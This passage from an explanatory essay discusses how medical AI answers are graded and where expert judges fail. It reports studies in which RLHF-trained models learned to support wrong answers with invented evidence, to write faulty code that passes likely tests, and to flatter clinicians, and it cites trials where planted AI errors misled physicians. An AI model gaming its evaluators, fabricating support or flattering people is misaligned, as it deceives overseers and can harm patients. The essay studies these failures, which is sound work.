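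A demonstration shows one acceptable answer to one question, along with its author's omissions and habits. A grading criterion such as "asks whether the patient is pregnant before recommending the drug" leaves the rest of the answer open, so a model can meet it with a better answer than the physician would have written. Several physicians can also correct a criterion before anyone uses it, and a grading program can apply it to any number of answers.

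A developer can also raise a model's score on grading criteria without improving its medical advice. Cruz and Rey-Blanco gained a point under OpenAI's grader mostly by avoiding the penalty for length. They also found that a more cautious checking model lowered their score, because it hedged where the rubrics gave credit for a definite recommendation. A definite recommendation may well be better for the patient, but only if the physicians who wrote the rubric were right.

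### Mistakes that the judge can't see

All these jobs require the expert to recognise a good answer. When a model's mistakes are too subtle for its judges to notice, training it on their approval also rewards wrong answers that look right. In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

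The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 on programming problems. Without being asked to, the models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try. People with more time would presumably have caught more of the errors, but physicians who review hundreds of thousands of answers are also short of time.

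Everett and colleagues link the same kind of training to flattery, since people may rate answers that agree with them more highly. In their trial, the model drifted towards the clinician's diagnoses, which is consistent with this explanation, but the trial didn't test the cause.

Experts can miss errors even when trained to look for them. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the AI's advice on three of six cases. In one, the patient had drooping eyelids and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, but the AI suggested another disease and supported it with a test result that wasn't in the case. Physicians who received the flawed advice averaged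 73.3%, and the others averaged 84.9%. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower in the group with flawed advice.

No group in that trial worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. A 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, which Bihorac also describes, made that comparison. The diagnostic accuracy of 457 American clinicians fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used barely helped.

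Judges may also lose skill as they come to rely on AI. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterward. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the decline.

Weak critics can still improve a stronger model's answers, as the experiments with small models showed, but only where they notice something useful. Writing criteria before anyone has seen the answer helps, because a persuasive answer can't influence which criteria are chosen. A persuasive answer can still influence whoever judges whether it meets the criteria, and a criterion can't cover a mistake that its author would also have made.

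To find out how far to trust a group of judges, a developer can insert known mistakes into good answers and count how many the physicians catch. The developer can then give less weight to their approval on the kinds of question where they miss the most. But someone has to understand a mistake to plant it, so the method can't measure how judges would handle mistakes that no available expert understands.
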